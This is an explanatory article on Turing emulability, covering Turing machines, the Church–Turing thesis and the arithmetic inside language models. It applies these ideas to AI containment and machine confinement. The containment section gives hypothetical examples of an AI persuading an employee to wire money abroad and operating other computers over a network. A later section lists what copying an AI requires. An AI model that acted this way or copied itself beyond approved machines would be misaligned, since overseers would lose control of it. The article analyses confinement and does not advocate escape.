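# Turing Emulability of AI Systems and What It Implies for Containment

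## What does "Turing-emulable" mean?

An information-processing system is Turing-emulable if a Turing machine can reproduce its behaviour step by step. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Ordinary computer programs are Turing-emulable, and so are the AI systems now in use, which are programs running on digital computers. This matters for AI containment, the effort to limit what an AI system can affect, because whatever one general-purpose computer can run, another can in principle run too. Judging whether this makes it impossible to keep an AI on a chosen set of machines requires some theory of computation.

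### Turing machines

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person employed to calculate by rote with pencil and paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) reduced that person's work to a few parts and described machines that could do it. He wanted to settle the "decision problem" of the title, a question in logic about whether a mechanical method exists for telling which formulas of a standard logical system are provable. He used the machines to reach the conclusion that no such method exists.

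A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which serve the same purpose as a person's memory of how far they have got in a procedure. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives a symbol to print or erase, a move of one square to the left or right, and the next state.

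Turing's first example prints the digits 0 and 1 alternately, without end. It has four rules, all of them for blank squares:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on an empty tape. It prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right again, leaving a square empty, and enters state 3. There it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4, where it moves right once more and returns to state 1. After these four steps the tape reads 0, blank, 1, blank, and the cycle repeats. Turing left alternate squares empty so that more complicated machines could use them for rough notes, which they can erase.

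He then gave a shorter table for the same digits, with one state and three rules. On a blank square the machine prints 0. On a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. The last digit on the tape now carries the information that the four states carried before.

The contents of the tape, the position of the scanned square, and the state determine everything a machine with a given table will do from then on. Turing called these three together the "complete configuration". Anyone who copies down the complete configuration can stop the machine and continue the run on a second machine with the same table, which will print the same digits the first would have printed.

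### The universal machine

Each machine so far has its own table, fixed when someone builds it. Turing then wrote the table as a string of symbols, like any other data. State 1 becomes DA, state 2 becomes DAA, and so on. A blank becomes D, the digit 0 becomes DC, and the digit 1 becomes DCC. R stands for a move to the right. The first rule in the table above (in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, enter state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA. Turing joined the four rules with semicolons and replaced each symbol with a digit, which turned the whole machine into a single 47-digit number.

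A machine in this form can go on another machine's tape. Turing designed one, the universal machine, that takes such a description and computes the same sequence as the machine described. Its tape begins with the list of rules. After the list comes a running record of the described machine's complete configurations, one after another. The universal machine works in a cycle:

1. It marks the state and the scanned symbol in the latest configuration on the record.
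2. It goes through the list of rules and compares the opening of each with the marked symbols until it finds the rule that applies.
3. If that rule prints a 0 or a 1, it prints the same digit as output.
4. It writes out the next complete configuration, with the rule carried out, and starts again.

For the four-rule machine, the record opens with state 1 on a blank square, coded as DA followed by D. The search finds the rule that begins DAD. The universal machine prints 0, then writes a new configuration in which the tape holds a 0, the scanned square is one to the right and the state is 2. The universal machine takes many steps to emulate each step of the described machine, so emulation takes longer. But its own table is finite and never changes. To give it a different job, someone replaces the list of rules on the tape.

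In modern terms, the list of rules is a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as having two parts, a memory that holds instructions and data and a control mechanism that reads the instructions and carries them out. It calls the machine a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. A laptop can run a spreadsheet and then a game because it can switch programs, just as Turing's machine does a different task when someone changes the list.

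### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing proved, by writing out the universal machine's table, that it can reproduce every Turing machine. How much of what people ordinarily call calculation Turing machines cover is a separate question, and the Church–Turing thesis is the standard answer. The thesis is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent claim and published it a few months before Turing.

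The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values can be found by an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if a person follows them without error, give the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry out the method with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

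Every Turing machine carries out an effective method, because its table is a set of instructions that a patient clerk could follow. The thesis is the converse, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A proof would have nothing exact to start from, because "effective method" is an everyday notion that relies on terms such as "insight" and "ingenuity", which have no exact definition. The logician Stephen Kleene therefore concluded in 1952 that the thesis cannot be proved and needs evidence instead. Turing had already conceded that all arguments for it must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

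Turing's own main argument is based on the clerk's limits. A person can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to distinguish. A person can also take in only so many symbols at a glance. In Turing's example, a reader checking a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 must compare the two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil. The person's attention shifts only a limited distance at a time, and the number of "states of mind" that matter to the work is finite. Given these limits, a Turing machine can do the clerk's job, with a machine state for each state of mind. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's account of mechanical procedure but doubted that minds in general have a finite number of states, since a mind in use keeps developing. The assumption of finitely many states looks safe for someone working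 by rote.

The other main support is that every serious attempt to define calculability exactly has picked out the same class of functions. Church defined it through repeated substitution in formulas, without mentioning machines, and other logicians tried still other approaches. Their agreement would be a strange coincidence if the class were an artefact of the design of Turing's machine.

Not everyone accepts that the Church–Turing thesis cannot be proved. In 2013 the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a special kind of deduction, in which each step follows logically from the instructions. If first-order logic can express every such deduction, then each valid one has a formal proof by Gödel's completeness theorem, and Turing had shown that his universal machine can find every formal proof of that kind. But that condition is itself a thesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia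 of Philosophy's account leaves room for the reply that Kripke's argument still relies on intuition, now about what first-order logic can express. Kripke and Kleene both thought the Church–Turing thesis was true, but disagreed about whether it could be proved.

The Church-Turing thesis covers less than many writers have claimed. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists well-known writers who overstated it, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1991 that Turing had proven that his machine can compute whatever any computer of any architecture can. Turing proved this only for Turing machines, and he argued for it for people working by rote. The claim that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, often called the physical form of the thesis, is separate and needs different evidence.

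### Emulable and complete

To show that a system is Turing-emulable, one needs a way to write its state at any moment as a finite string of symbols, and a rule-following procedure that turns this string, together with any input that arrives, into the next one. A Turing machine can then go through the system's history one state at a time. An emulation must reproduce these intermediate states as well as the output. The four-rule and three-rule machines above print the same digits but pass through different states, so neither emulates the other. The universal machine writes out every intermediate configuration of the machine it emulates.

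Turing-emulability is easily confused with its converse, Turing-completeness, which is the ability to emulate any Turing machine. A basic pocket calculator is Turing-emulable but not Turing-complete. Its state consists of the digits on the display, perhaps one stored number, and a pending operation. Each key press changes this state by a fixed rule, so a Turing machine can keep the state on its tape and apply the rule. The calculator can't emulate every Turing machine, because it has nowhere to store another machine's rules and can't repeat a step or choose between two steps unless a person presses the keys. Logicians have also described theoretical machines that are Turing-complete but not Turing-emulable.

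Turing completeness is a low bar that nearly every programming language meets if one ignores limits on memory. A Turing-complete system can still be impractical to use. Konrad Zuse's Z3, a German computer from 1941, had no instruction for jumping to different parts of a program depending on a result. Raúl Rojas showed in 1998 that the Z3 was nevertheless Turing-complete in theory, provided that its program was long enough to work through both sides of every choice, which would be impractical.

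For a computer to run an AI, the AI must be Turing-emulable and the computer must be Turing-complete, or close enough to run that AI. Whether the AI is also Turing-complete doesn't matter, just as it doesn't for the calculator.

### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no computer that anyone has built is a universal machine, because a universal machine has to handle tapes of any length and every real memory is finite. The four-rule machine moves one square to the right at each step, so on a tape of a million squares it reaches the end after a million steps, with half a million digits printed. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has the same limit on a larger scale. Its memory holds about 128 billion bits, which can take a finite number of different patterns, at most 2 to the power of 128 billion.

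Real computers have limited memory, but computer scientists still call them universal, "given enough memory". A laptop already has every kind of instruction that a universal machine needs, and its owner can add storage without changing the processor. An emulation on a real computer succeeds as long as the emulating program, the description of the emulated machine, and that machine's working data all fit into storage together. If they don't fit, the run can't continue until someone adds more storage. For any particular AI system, the question is therefore how many gigabytes the emulation needs, rather than whether the computer is universal.

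### Containment and machine confinement

Containment means limiting what an AI system can affect. Machine confinement is the narrower aim of ensuring that runnable copies of the AI exist only on specified machines. A stolen copy does not count as runnable if the thief cannot decrypt it.

Either aim can fail while the other succeeds. If a company keeps its AI on a single guarded server and nobody ever copies it, confinement has held. Containment has still failed if the AI persuades an employee to wire money abroad, or if it can operate other people's computers through the server's network connection. When someone leaks a chess program onto the internet and thousands of people install it, confinement has failed, but containment holds because the program affects nothing except games of chess. An argument that an AI could run on other machines is therefore mainly about confinement. It bears on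 containment only as far as containment depends on controlling where the copies are.

An AI is software, so emulability means that any general-purpose computer can run it if that computer already has the program and enough memory and time. This does not by itself show that nobody can keep an AI on particular machines, because that depends on whether anyone can stop other computers from getting the program.

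## Why can an ordinary computer run today's AI systems?

Today's AI systems are programs, so anyone who has the code can examine the steps they carry out. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. It does this with matrix multiplications and a few simple functions, all of which consist of arithmetic on fixed-length strings of bits. That arithmetic consists of logical steps that any processor can perform, so the model is Turing-emulable. Random choices, conversation history and tools lie outside the model, so they need separate treatment.

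### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A small program called the tokenizer replaces each token with its number on a fixed list. Given a string of these numbers, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The surrounding program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs. The string can't be longer than a fixed limit, called the context window.

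In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) wrote a complete model of this kind in 200 lines of Python. It trains on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Its tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name, and its context window holds 16 tokens. Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithm of a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and that "everything else is just efficiency".

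The model in microgpt has 4,192 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Apart from some rescaling and a few extra additions, it processes a token as follows:

1. It looks up a row of 16 numbers for the token and another row for the token's position, and adds the two.
2. It multiplies the result by three tables of weights, which gives three new rows called the query, the key and the value. It stores the key and the value.
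3. It multiplies the query with each stored key, number by number, and sums the products to get a score for each token so far. It uses the scores to take a weighted average of the stored values. This step is "attention", and it is the only point at which earlier tokens affect the current one.
4. It multiplies the result by more tables of weights, replacing negative numbers with zero along the way.
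5. It multiplies by a last table to get 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and converts them to probabilities.

Larger models repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with different weights. Almost all the work is multiplying rows of numbers by tables of weights (matrix multiplication). The rest uses division, square roots and exponentials, and some designs also use sines and cosines to mark a token's position.

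A model's token list and window are both finite, so it can receive only a finite number of different full windows. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, use this to show that a finite list of rules, one for each full window, can replace any model that always gives the same output for the same input. For microgpt, the list would have 27^16 rules, or about 80 billion trillion. That is far too many to store, but a Turing machine's table can be any finite size, so the list's existence is enough to make the model Turing-emulable. Microgpt's weights are a practical way to compute the same outputs from a few thousand numbers.

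### One neuron in binary

The basic unit of these calculations is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. In a common design, it then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A table of weights holds the weights for a row of neurons that share the same inputs.

Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1. Its total is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) + 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. A processor can do this with four-bit numbers, in which patterns that begin with 1 stand for negative numbers:

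| Step | What the processor does | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 3 by 2 | shift each bit one place left | 0011 becomes 0110 | 6 |
| Multiply 4 by −1 | flip each bit, then add 1 | 0100 becomes 1011, then 1100 | −4 |
| Add the products | add, and drop the carry at the left end | 0110 + 1100 gives 0010 | 2 |
| Add the bias | add | 0010 + 0001 gives 0011 | 3 |
| Replace a negative total with zero | check the leftmost bit, which is 0 | 0011 stays as it is | 3 |

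Binary addition works column by column from the right, as on paper. Each column has two bits and a carry from the previous column, which can be 0 or 1. The result in that column is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. A processor handles the eight possible cases with a few logic gates, and a Turing machine handles them with a few rules. Multiplication combines shifts and additions. For example, a processor can multiply a number by 5 by shifting it two places left and adding the original number.

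Real models use longer bit patterns. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and code, hosts a version of llama2.c, a short program by Karpathy that runs models with Meta's Llama 2 design. This version stores most weights as eight-bit whole numbers. It divides the weights into groups and scales each group so that its largest weight becomes 127 or −127. If the largest weight in a group is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 50. The program stores the scale alongside the group. The main loop multiplies whole numbers and adds up the products, as in the neuron above, and then applies the scales. According to a comment in the code, the program spends by far the most time in the function that contains this loop.

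Many models use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of bits for the digits and the exponent. Adding or multiplying them takes shifts, whole-number arithmetic and a rule for rounding. Chips can differ in how they round a long sum, so an exact emulation has to follow the original chip's rules. Exponentials and square roots use the same operations but take more steps. A function that turns one 32-bit number into another could even be stored as a lookup table with about 4.3 billion entries, which would take up 17 gigabytes on a laptop's drive.

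### Billions of weights

The neuron above has two weights and needed two multiplications and two additions, or two operations per weight. The same rule holds for whole models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how performance changes with size, puts the number of operations per token at roughly

2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (tokens in the window) × (width of the model)

where N is the number of weights, leaving out lookup tables, and the width is the length of the rows of numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) attributes the factor of two to the pairing of each multiplication with an addition. The other term is for attention, which has more stored keys and values to go through as the text gets longer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts operations in the same way.

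For each token, microgpt multiplies by 3,504 of its weights and only looks up rows from the rest. The multiplications and additions for those weights come to 7,008 operations, and attention adds 512. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would take about two hours to work out the probabilities for one letter of a name. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take the same person more than 6,000 years per token. These estimates count only the weights in use, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights idle for any given token.

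A larger model needs more operations, but they are still additions and multiplications. Data centres run large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of multiplications at once. An ordinary processor performs only a few at a time, so it is slower, but it reaches the same result if it rounds in the same way. Image generators and speech recognisers also consist of neural networks, so an ordinary computer can run them too.

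### Random choices

The program still has to use the probabilities to choose each token of the reply. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random, so that a token with a probability of 0.3 comes up about three times in ten.

Programs usually make such draws with a pseudorandom generator, a short calculation whose results look random. The generator in llama2.c keeps a single 64-bit number. For each draw, it shifts a copy of the number and combines the copy with the original, repeating this step three times in all. It then multiplies the result by a constant and turns the leading bits into a fraction between 0 and 1. The program adds up the tokens' probabilities in order and picks the token that takes the total above the fraction. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the fraction is 0.6, the program picks the second.

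The generator's starting number, or seed, determines all its later draws. By default, llama2.c takes the seed from the computer's clock, but the user can set it. Running the same program with the same seed, settings and prompt will produce the same text.

Some computers get random bits from physical noise. A Turing machine has no source of noise, but to reproduce a particular run, someone can record the bits and write them on the tape as part of the input. Someone who has no recording can supply fresh random bits. The emulation will then probably write different sentences from the original run, as would a second run of the original system.

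### Conversation history and tools

A model on its own keeps nothing from one message to the next. Karpathy calls it "a stateless function", meaning that its output depends only on its input. A chatbot can refer to an earlier message because the program around the model saves the conversation and passes it in again. The program also keeps the keys and values from attention, but only to save time, since it could recompute them from the text.

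Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, give a formal description of the whole arrangement, which they call a fixed Transformer system. A transformer is the type of neural network used in most language models, including microgpt. The system has three parts:

- T, the model, which turns the text in the window into probabilities for the next token.
- D, the decoding rule, which picks a token from the probabilities. It can take the most probable token or draw one with a fixed seed.
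- C, the context manager, which stores text and decides what goes into the window.

In each round, C fills the window, T computes the probabilities, D picks a token, and C updates the stored text. This repeats until C reaches a stopping condition. A Turing machine can reproduce the system if it can reproduce each part and run the parts in this order. T is arithmetic, and D is either a comparison or a seeded draw. In today's products, C is ordinary software that copies, cuts and searches text.

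C can also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code, and it can keep notes in a database. A Turing machine can emulate any tool that is software, along with the rest of C. Replies from a live website or a person answering emails count as input, like a user's messages, because the website and the person are not part of the AI. An emulation that receives the same replies as the original will do the same things. An emulation that can't reach the website will diverge from the original at the first page it fails to load, even though it is still running the AI correctly.

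### Turing-complete transformers

Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can emulate any Turing machine. Turing-emulability is the converse, that a Turing machine can emulate the transformer, so a language model that wasn't Turing-complete would still run on a laptop.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules for editing a string of symbols. Each rule applies to a particular pair of symbols at the front of the string and adds one or two symbols to the end, after which the system deletes the first symbol. The researchers wrote a prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all 2,027 rules correctly when it always chose the most probable token. They concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer if the program around it can feed it a string of any length.

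Cui and colleagues object that most other proofs assume the context window or the precision of the numbers grows with the input. In a deployed model, both are fixed. Such proofs therefore describe a family of larger and larger models and don't show that any one of them is Turing-complete. Similarly, an electronic circuit for adding eight-bit numbers can't add longer ones, so an engineer has to build a bigger circuit for each length.

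Once the model is fixed, they argue, the power of the system depends more on the context manager than on the model. They compare the systems by how much memory a Turing machine of equal power would need:

| What the context manager does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary when the window fills up | at most a Turing machine with constant space |
| Adds one token to the end of the text and drops one from the front | a Turing machine with linear space |
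| Adds up to two tokens to the end and drops one from the front | any Turing machine |
| Reads from and writes to an outside memory | any Turing machine |

Constant space means that the working memory stays the same size however long the input is. A window has a finite number of possible contents, so if the input can be long enough, two different beginnings will leave the same summary. The system then can't tell them apart, which is why it can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. Linear space means that memory grows in proportion to the input. A system uses linear space when it adds one token for each token it drops, because the text stays as long as the input was. If it can add two, the text can grow without limit.

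These limits apply only to simple context managers. If C can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whichever model it uses, so a coding assistant that summarises its history and also runs code is not limited to constant space.

All four systems are Turing-emulable, but they differ in how much storage an emulation needs. To prove the limit for summarising, Cui and colleagues described a Turing machine that carries out the system's steps one at a time, so their proof also shows that the system can be emulated. The machine's working memory never grows, but it must be large enough to hold the model. Emulating a system with an outside memory also requires room for whatever the system stores there.

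### What has to be copied

To move an AI to another computer and carry on where it left off, someone has to copy or supply:

- The weights, which hold what the model learned in training.
- The code that runs the model, including the tokenizer, the decoding rule and the context manager.
- The saved state, meaning the conversation so far and any notes or databases. For an exact continuation this includes the current number in the random generator.
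- Access to the AI's tools, such as network connections, accounts and passwords.

A second Turing machine can continue the first one's run if it has the same rules and the first one's complete configuration. In an AI system, the weights, code and saved state correspond to these. If the saved state is missing, the copy is the same model with no record of its earlier work. A copy without tool access can still write text but can't send an email. Without the weights there is no copy, because the code contains nothing the model learned.

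Code is easier to replace than weights, since a programmer who knows a model's design can write new code. Karpathy's llama2.c, which Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates to July 2023, needed about 700 lines of C and no specialised AI software to run a model. The main file has since grown to about 973 lines, according to the guide *llama2.c*. The eight-bit version first reads seven whole numbers that describe the model's shape, such as its number of layers, and then reads the weights. The same program can therefore run any model of the same design, much as the universal machine can run any list of rules. Commercial systems need far more code to serve many users quickly and to connect the model to tools.

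Such a small program is also easy to adapt to other machines. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company ran llama2.c on a second-hand £118.88 PC with a Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. Using a model with 260,000 weights, the PC generated a short story. A modern compiler, the software that translates code into a processor's instructions, didn't work for such an old machine, so the team used a 26-year-old one. It accepted only an early form of C, so the team had to move the variable declarations to the start of each function. The program was ported rather than emulated, because it ran in the Pentium's own instructions.

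## Could an AI be built that no ordinary computer could emulate?

An ordinary computer cannot emulate a system, even in principle, if no finite string of symbols can record the system's state or if no algorithm can compute what it does next. Theorists have described several such machines, but nobody has shown that one can be built. Other systems could be emulated in principle, but doing so would take too much time or memory, or would require measurements that nobody can make.

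### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Digital computers are emulable because engineers designed them to apply rules to strings of bits. Whether an ordinary computer could emulate any other device depends on physics. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version of it in 1985. Wolfram's version assumes that space has a finite number of dimensions, and that physical systems hold a finite density of information and transmit it at a finite rate. Under these assumptions, a device of limited size would contain only a finite amount of information to copy.

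Deutsch pointed out that classical physics doesn't fit the thesis because it describes positions and speeds with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and a Turing machine can't represent most of them. He suggested that a quantum computer could be the universal machine, provided that quantum mechanics describes every physical process. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer to any chosen accuracy, though often very slowly, so under Deutsch's version a device that ordinary computers can't simulate is unlikely to exist.

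The main evidence for the thesis is that physicists routinely use computers to work out what their theories predict, and no experiment has revealed a process that provably cannot be computed. This evidence is incomplete because physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

A device that could tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever would refute the thesis, because no Turing machine can solve this "halting problem" for every program. Confirming that a device had solved it would be difficult. If the device's answer was "stops", someone could run the program and wait for it to stop, but no amount of waiting would confirm "runs forever". A Turing machine could also produce any finite list of correct answers from a lookup table. Physicists would therefore need a well-tested theory of how the device worked as well as a long record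 of correct answers.

### Analog networks and hypercomputers

An analog neural network represents numbers with physical quantities such as voltages, which an idealised model can treat as exact real numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied idealised networks with a fixed number of neurons in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*. They found that such networks can compute anything if their running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input. If the time can grow only as a fixed power of the length, the networks can't compute everything, but they can still compute some things that no Turing machine can. If the weights are fractions, the networks can compute only what Turing machines can.

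The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a weight. Suppose someone numbers all possible programs and chooses a weight between 0 and 1 whose nth digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network can read the digits in order by repeatedly multiplying the weight by ten and removing the whole-number part, so it can solve the halting problem by looking up the answer. There are about 2^L programs that are L bits long, so the number of steps needed to reach the right digit can grow exponentially with the program's length.

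The logician Martin Davis objected that such results only show that non-computable inputs give non-computable outputs. Someone would have to set the weight, and no procedure could supply its digits. A weight set at random would almost certainly be non-computable, but its digits would be meaningless.

Reading the digits is also physically impossible beyond the first few. If the length of a one-metre rod represents the weight, the tenth digit corresponds to about the width of an atom. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any amount of analog noise reduces these networks to the power of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. Noise blurs nearby values together, so the network can reliably tell apart only a finite number of states. Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise,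 such a network can't even recognise whether a string of arbitrary length begins with 0. Each step adds a disturbance that can occasionally be large, and over a long enough string the information about the first symbol is lost.

Younger (2017) described tests of whether OpticARNN, a physical machine of this kind, has super-Turing power. As with the halting problem, a finite number of correct answers can't establish such power on its own.

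Exact real weights would therefore break emulability in principle, but a noisy physical network doesn't. An ordinary computer can store each quantity to a few more digits than the noise leaves intact and add its own random noise. Strictly speaking, this is a simulation, because it reproduces how the device tends to behave but not its exact states. In some networks tiny differences grow quickly, so the simulation will drift away from any particular run of the device, just as two runs of the device would drift apart. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) treats digital, analog and quantum computation as equal in power in principle, which is right for analog devices only if they are noisy.

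Analog networks with exact weights are one kind of hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that computes what no Turing machine can. Another is the Zeno machine, which takes one minute for its first step and halves the time for each step after that. It completes infinitely many steps in two minutes, so it could run any program and determine whether it ever stops. Some solutions of Einstein's equations also allow an observer who falls into a rotating black hole to receive the result of an endless calculation made outside it. In principle, no ordinary computer could emulate these machines, but they require infinitely fast parts or unlimited time and storage, and nobody knows how to build one.

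### Randomness

If someone flips a coin forever and writes down the results, the sequence will almost certainly be one that no Turing machine can print from an empty tape. An emulation can reproduce that sequence only from a recording. But people who copy a random device usually want to emulate its distribution, so that the copy gives each possible output with the same probability as the original, rather than repeat one particular run.

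Suppose a device answers "yes" with probability 0.3. A computer with a supply of fair random bits can use ten of them to draw a whole number from 0 to 1,023 and answer "yes" if the number is below 307. The computer then answers "yes" with probability 307/1,024, or about 0.2998. Someone who sees one answer and guesses whether it came from the device or the computer will be right at most 50.01 per cent of the time. Each further bit at least halves the largest possible error.

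If the computer has no physical source of random bits, it can use a pseudorandom generator instead. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different runs, while 500 coin flips have 2^500 possible outcomes, so the emulation will never produce most of the outcomes that the original could. But with a well-designed generator and a long enough seed, nobody knows a practical way to tell the emulation from the original. Randomness therefore doesn't stop anyone from making a copy that behaves the same way.

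### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, but before measurement a group of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^n possible n-bit patterns. The amplitudes determine how likely each pattern is to appear.

The direct way to emulate the machine is to store every amplitude and update them all at each operation. An amplitude takes 16 bytes at ordinary precision, so 50 qubits need 2^50 × 16 bytes, or about 18 petabytes. That is as much memory as about a million 16-gigabyte laptops have, and every extra qubit doubles it. A computer can save memory by working out one amplitude at a time. It goes through every path by which the calculation could lead to the corresponding pattern of 0s and 1s, adds up the contributions and stores only the running total. The number of paths, and therefore the running time, can grow exponentially with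 the number of operations.

An ordinary computer can, in principle, compute anything a quantum computer can. But if an AI relied on a large quantum computer for calculations with no known classical shortcut, ordinary computers couldn't run it at a useful speed. Another quantum computer of the same size could run its program, but a run in progress would be harder to duplicate, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

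### Penrose's argument about minds

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued since *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding is not computable. His argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning consisted of following such rules, the mathematician could still work out the unprovable sentence and see that it is true. He concluded that the reasoning doesn't consist of following rules, and he proposed that the brain uses undiscovered physics linking quantum mechanics and gravity.

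The main reply to Penrose is that the Gödel sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent. A computer can prove that if the rules are consistent, then the sentence is true. To go further than the computer, the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning, written out as rules, never leads to a contradiction. People make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so they are in no position to know this. Even if Penrose were right that no computer could emulate a brain in principle, the same would be true of an AI only if engineers built it to use the same physics.

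### Mortal computation

Some hardware could make an AI impossible to copy, even if a Turing machine could compute everything that hardware does. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) discusses an idea that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published in 2022 as "mortal computation". On ordinary computers, the same weights work on any copy of the hardware, so what a network has learned can be kept after its machine stops working. Hinton considered networks that learn to use the unknown quirks of one physical device, such as variations in its wiring. Their weights are useful only on that device, so what they have learned is lost when it stops working.

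Two analog chips of the same design can need different settings. Suppose a connection on chip A passes on 80 per cent of the signal it should, and the same connection on chip B passes on 125 per cent. If the network needs a strength of 1 there, training on chip A will settle on 1.25, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Copying that setting to chip B gives a strength of 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Errors like this at millions of connections would make the copied settings useless. The engineers may never have measured each chip's deviations, because training compensates for them automatically.

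Engineers might accept this because analog chips could be faster and use much less power. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), such gains come from using the hardware's natural physics to do the calculation. Manufacturing variation then affects the calculation, which ties each trained network to its own device.

Kleiner distinguishes two ways to read Hinton. On the "epistemic" reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that no outside programmer knows in full. Chip A fits this reading, since anyone who knew the 80 per cent figure, and the equivalent for every other connection, could emulate it. On the "ontic" reading, the device uses properties of its hardware that go beyond what a Turing machine can compute. The variations Hinton describes aren't enough to establish this, because a computer can calculate the effect of an irregular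 connection once someone has measured it. Kleiner also argues that consciousness, if it is a computation, must be a mortal one. However, an emulation could behave like the original whether or not it was conscious.

On the epistemic reading, mortal computation prevents emulation only in practice. To copy chip A exactly, someone would have to measure every connection to within its noise, perhaps while the chip's properties drifted with age. That difficulty would help with machine confinement, because a thief who took the stored settings would have no working copy. The thief could still query the chip many times and train an ordinary digital model to imitate its answers. That model wouldn't emulate the chip, but it might be good enough to use.

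Analog hardware is still far too small for the largest models. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the biggest programmable arrays of analog resistors hold about a million weights each, and that a chip with several arrays holds fewer than 100 million. The largest AI models have about a trillion. The paper proposes giving up programmability and building a trained model into the structure of a material. In its main example, tiny variations in a block of glass represent the weights. Pulses of light carry the input through the glass, which changes them, and detectors read the output.

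The makers of such a block would start from a model they had already trained, so they would probably have its weights in a file. Other digital models could be too large to run at a useful speed. Wright and colleagues calculate that a model with 10^18 weights would fill an exabyte (a million terabytes) at one byte per weight. A computer that read a trillion bits a second would need about 90 days to read it once. Spreading the model over thousands of computers would shorten this, but the hardware would be very expensive. The proposal rests on rough calculations, and Wright and colleagues list major research problems that engineers would have to solve first.

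### Neuromorphic chips and living neurons

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) gives examples including IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker. Each has many small processors with their own local memory, which exchange short messages that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons. All three are digital, so an ordinary computer can emulate them, though it may be slower and use more energy. Other researchers work with memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Analog memristor networks can vary from device to device, which can make them mortal in Hinton's sense.

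Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware always do particular parts of its work, and only for that system. Human brains are fairly enbrained because the visual cortex, for example, handles vision for one person throughout life. Today's AI systems are not, because a GPU works on one layer of a network and then another, often for many users at once, and two replies in the same conversation may come from different machines. Shiller expects data centres to keep using flexible hardware because it is cheaper to share, and expects robots to move towards enbrained chips because they need quick responses and low power use.

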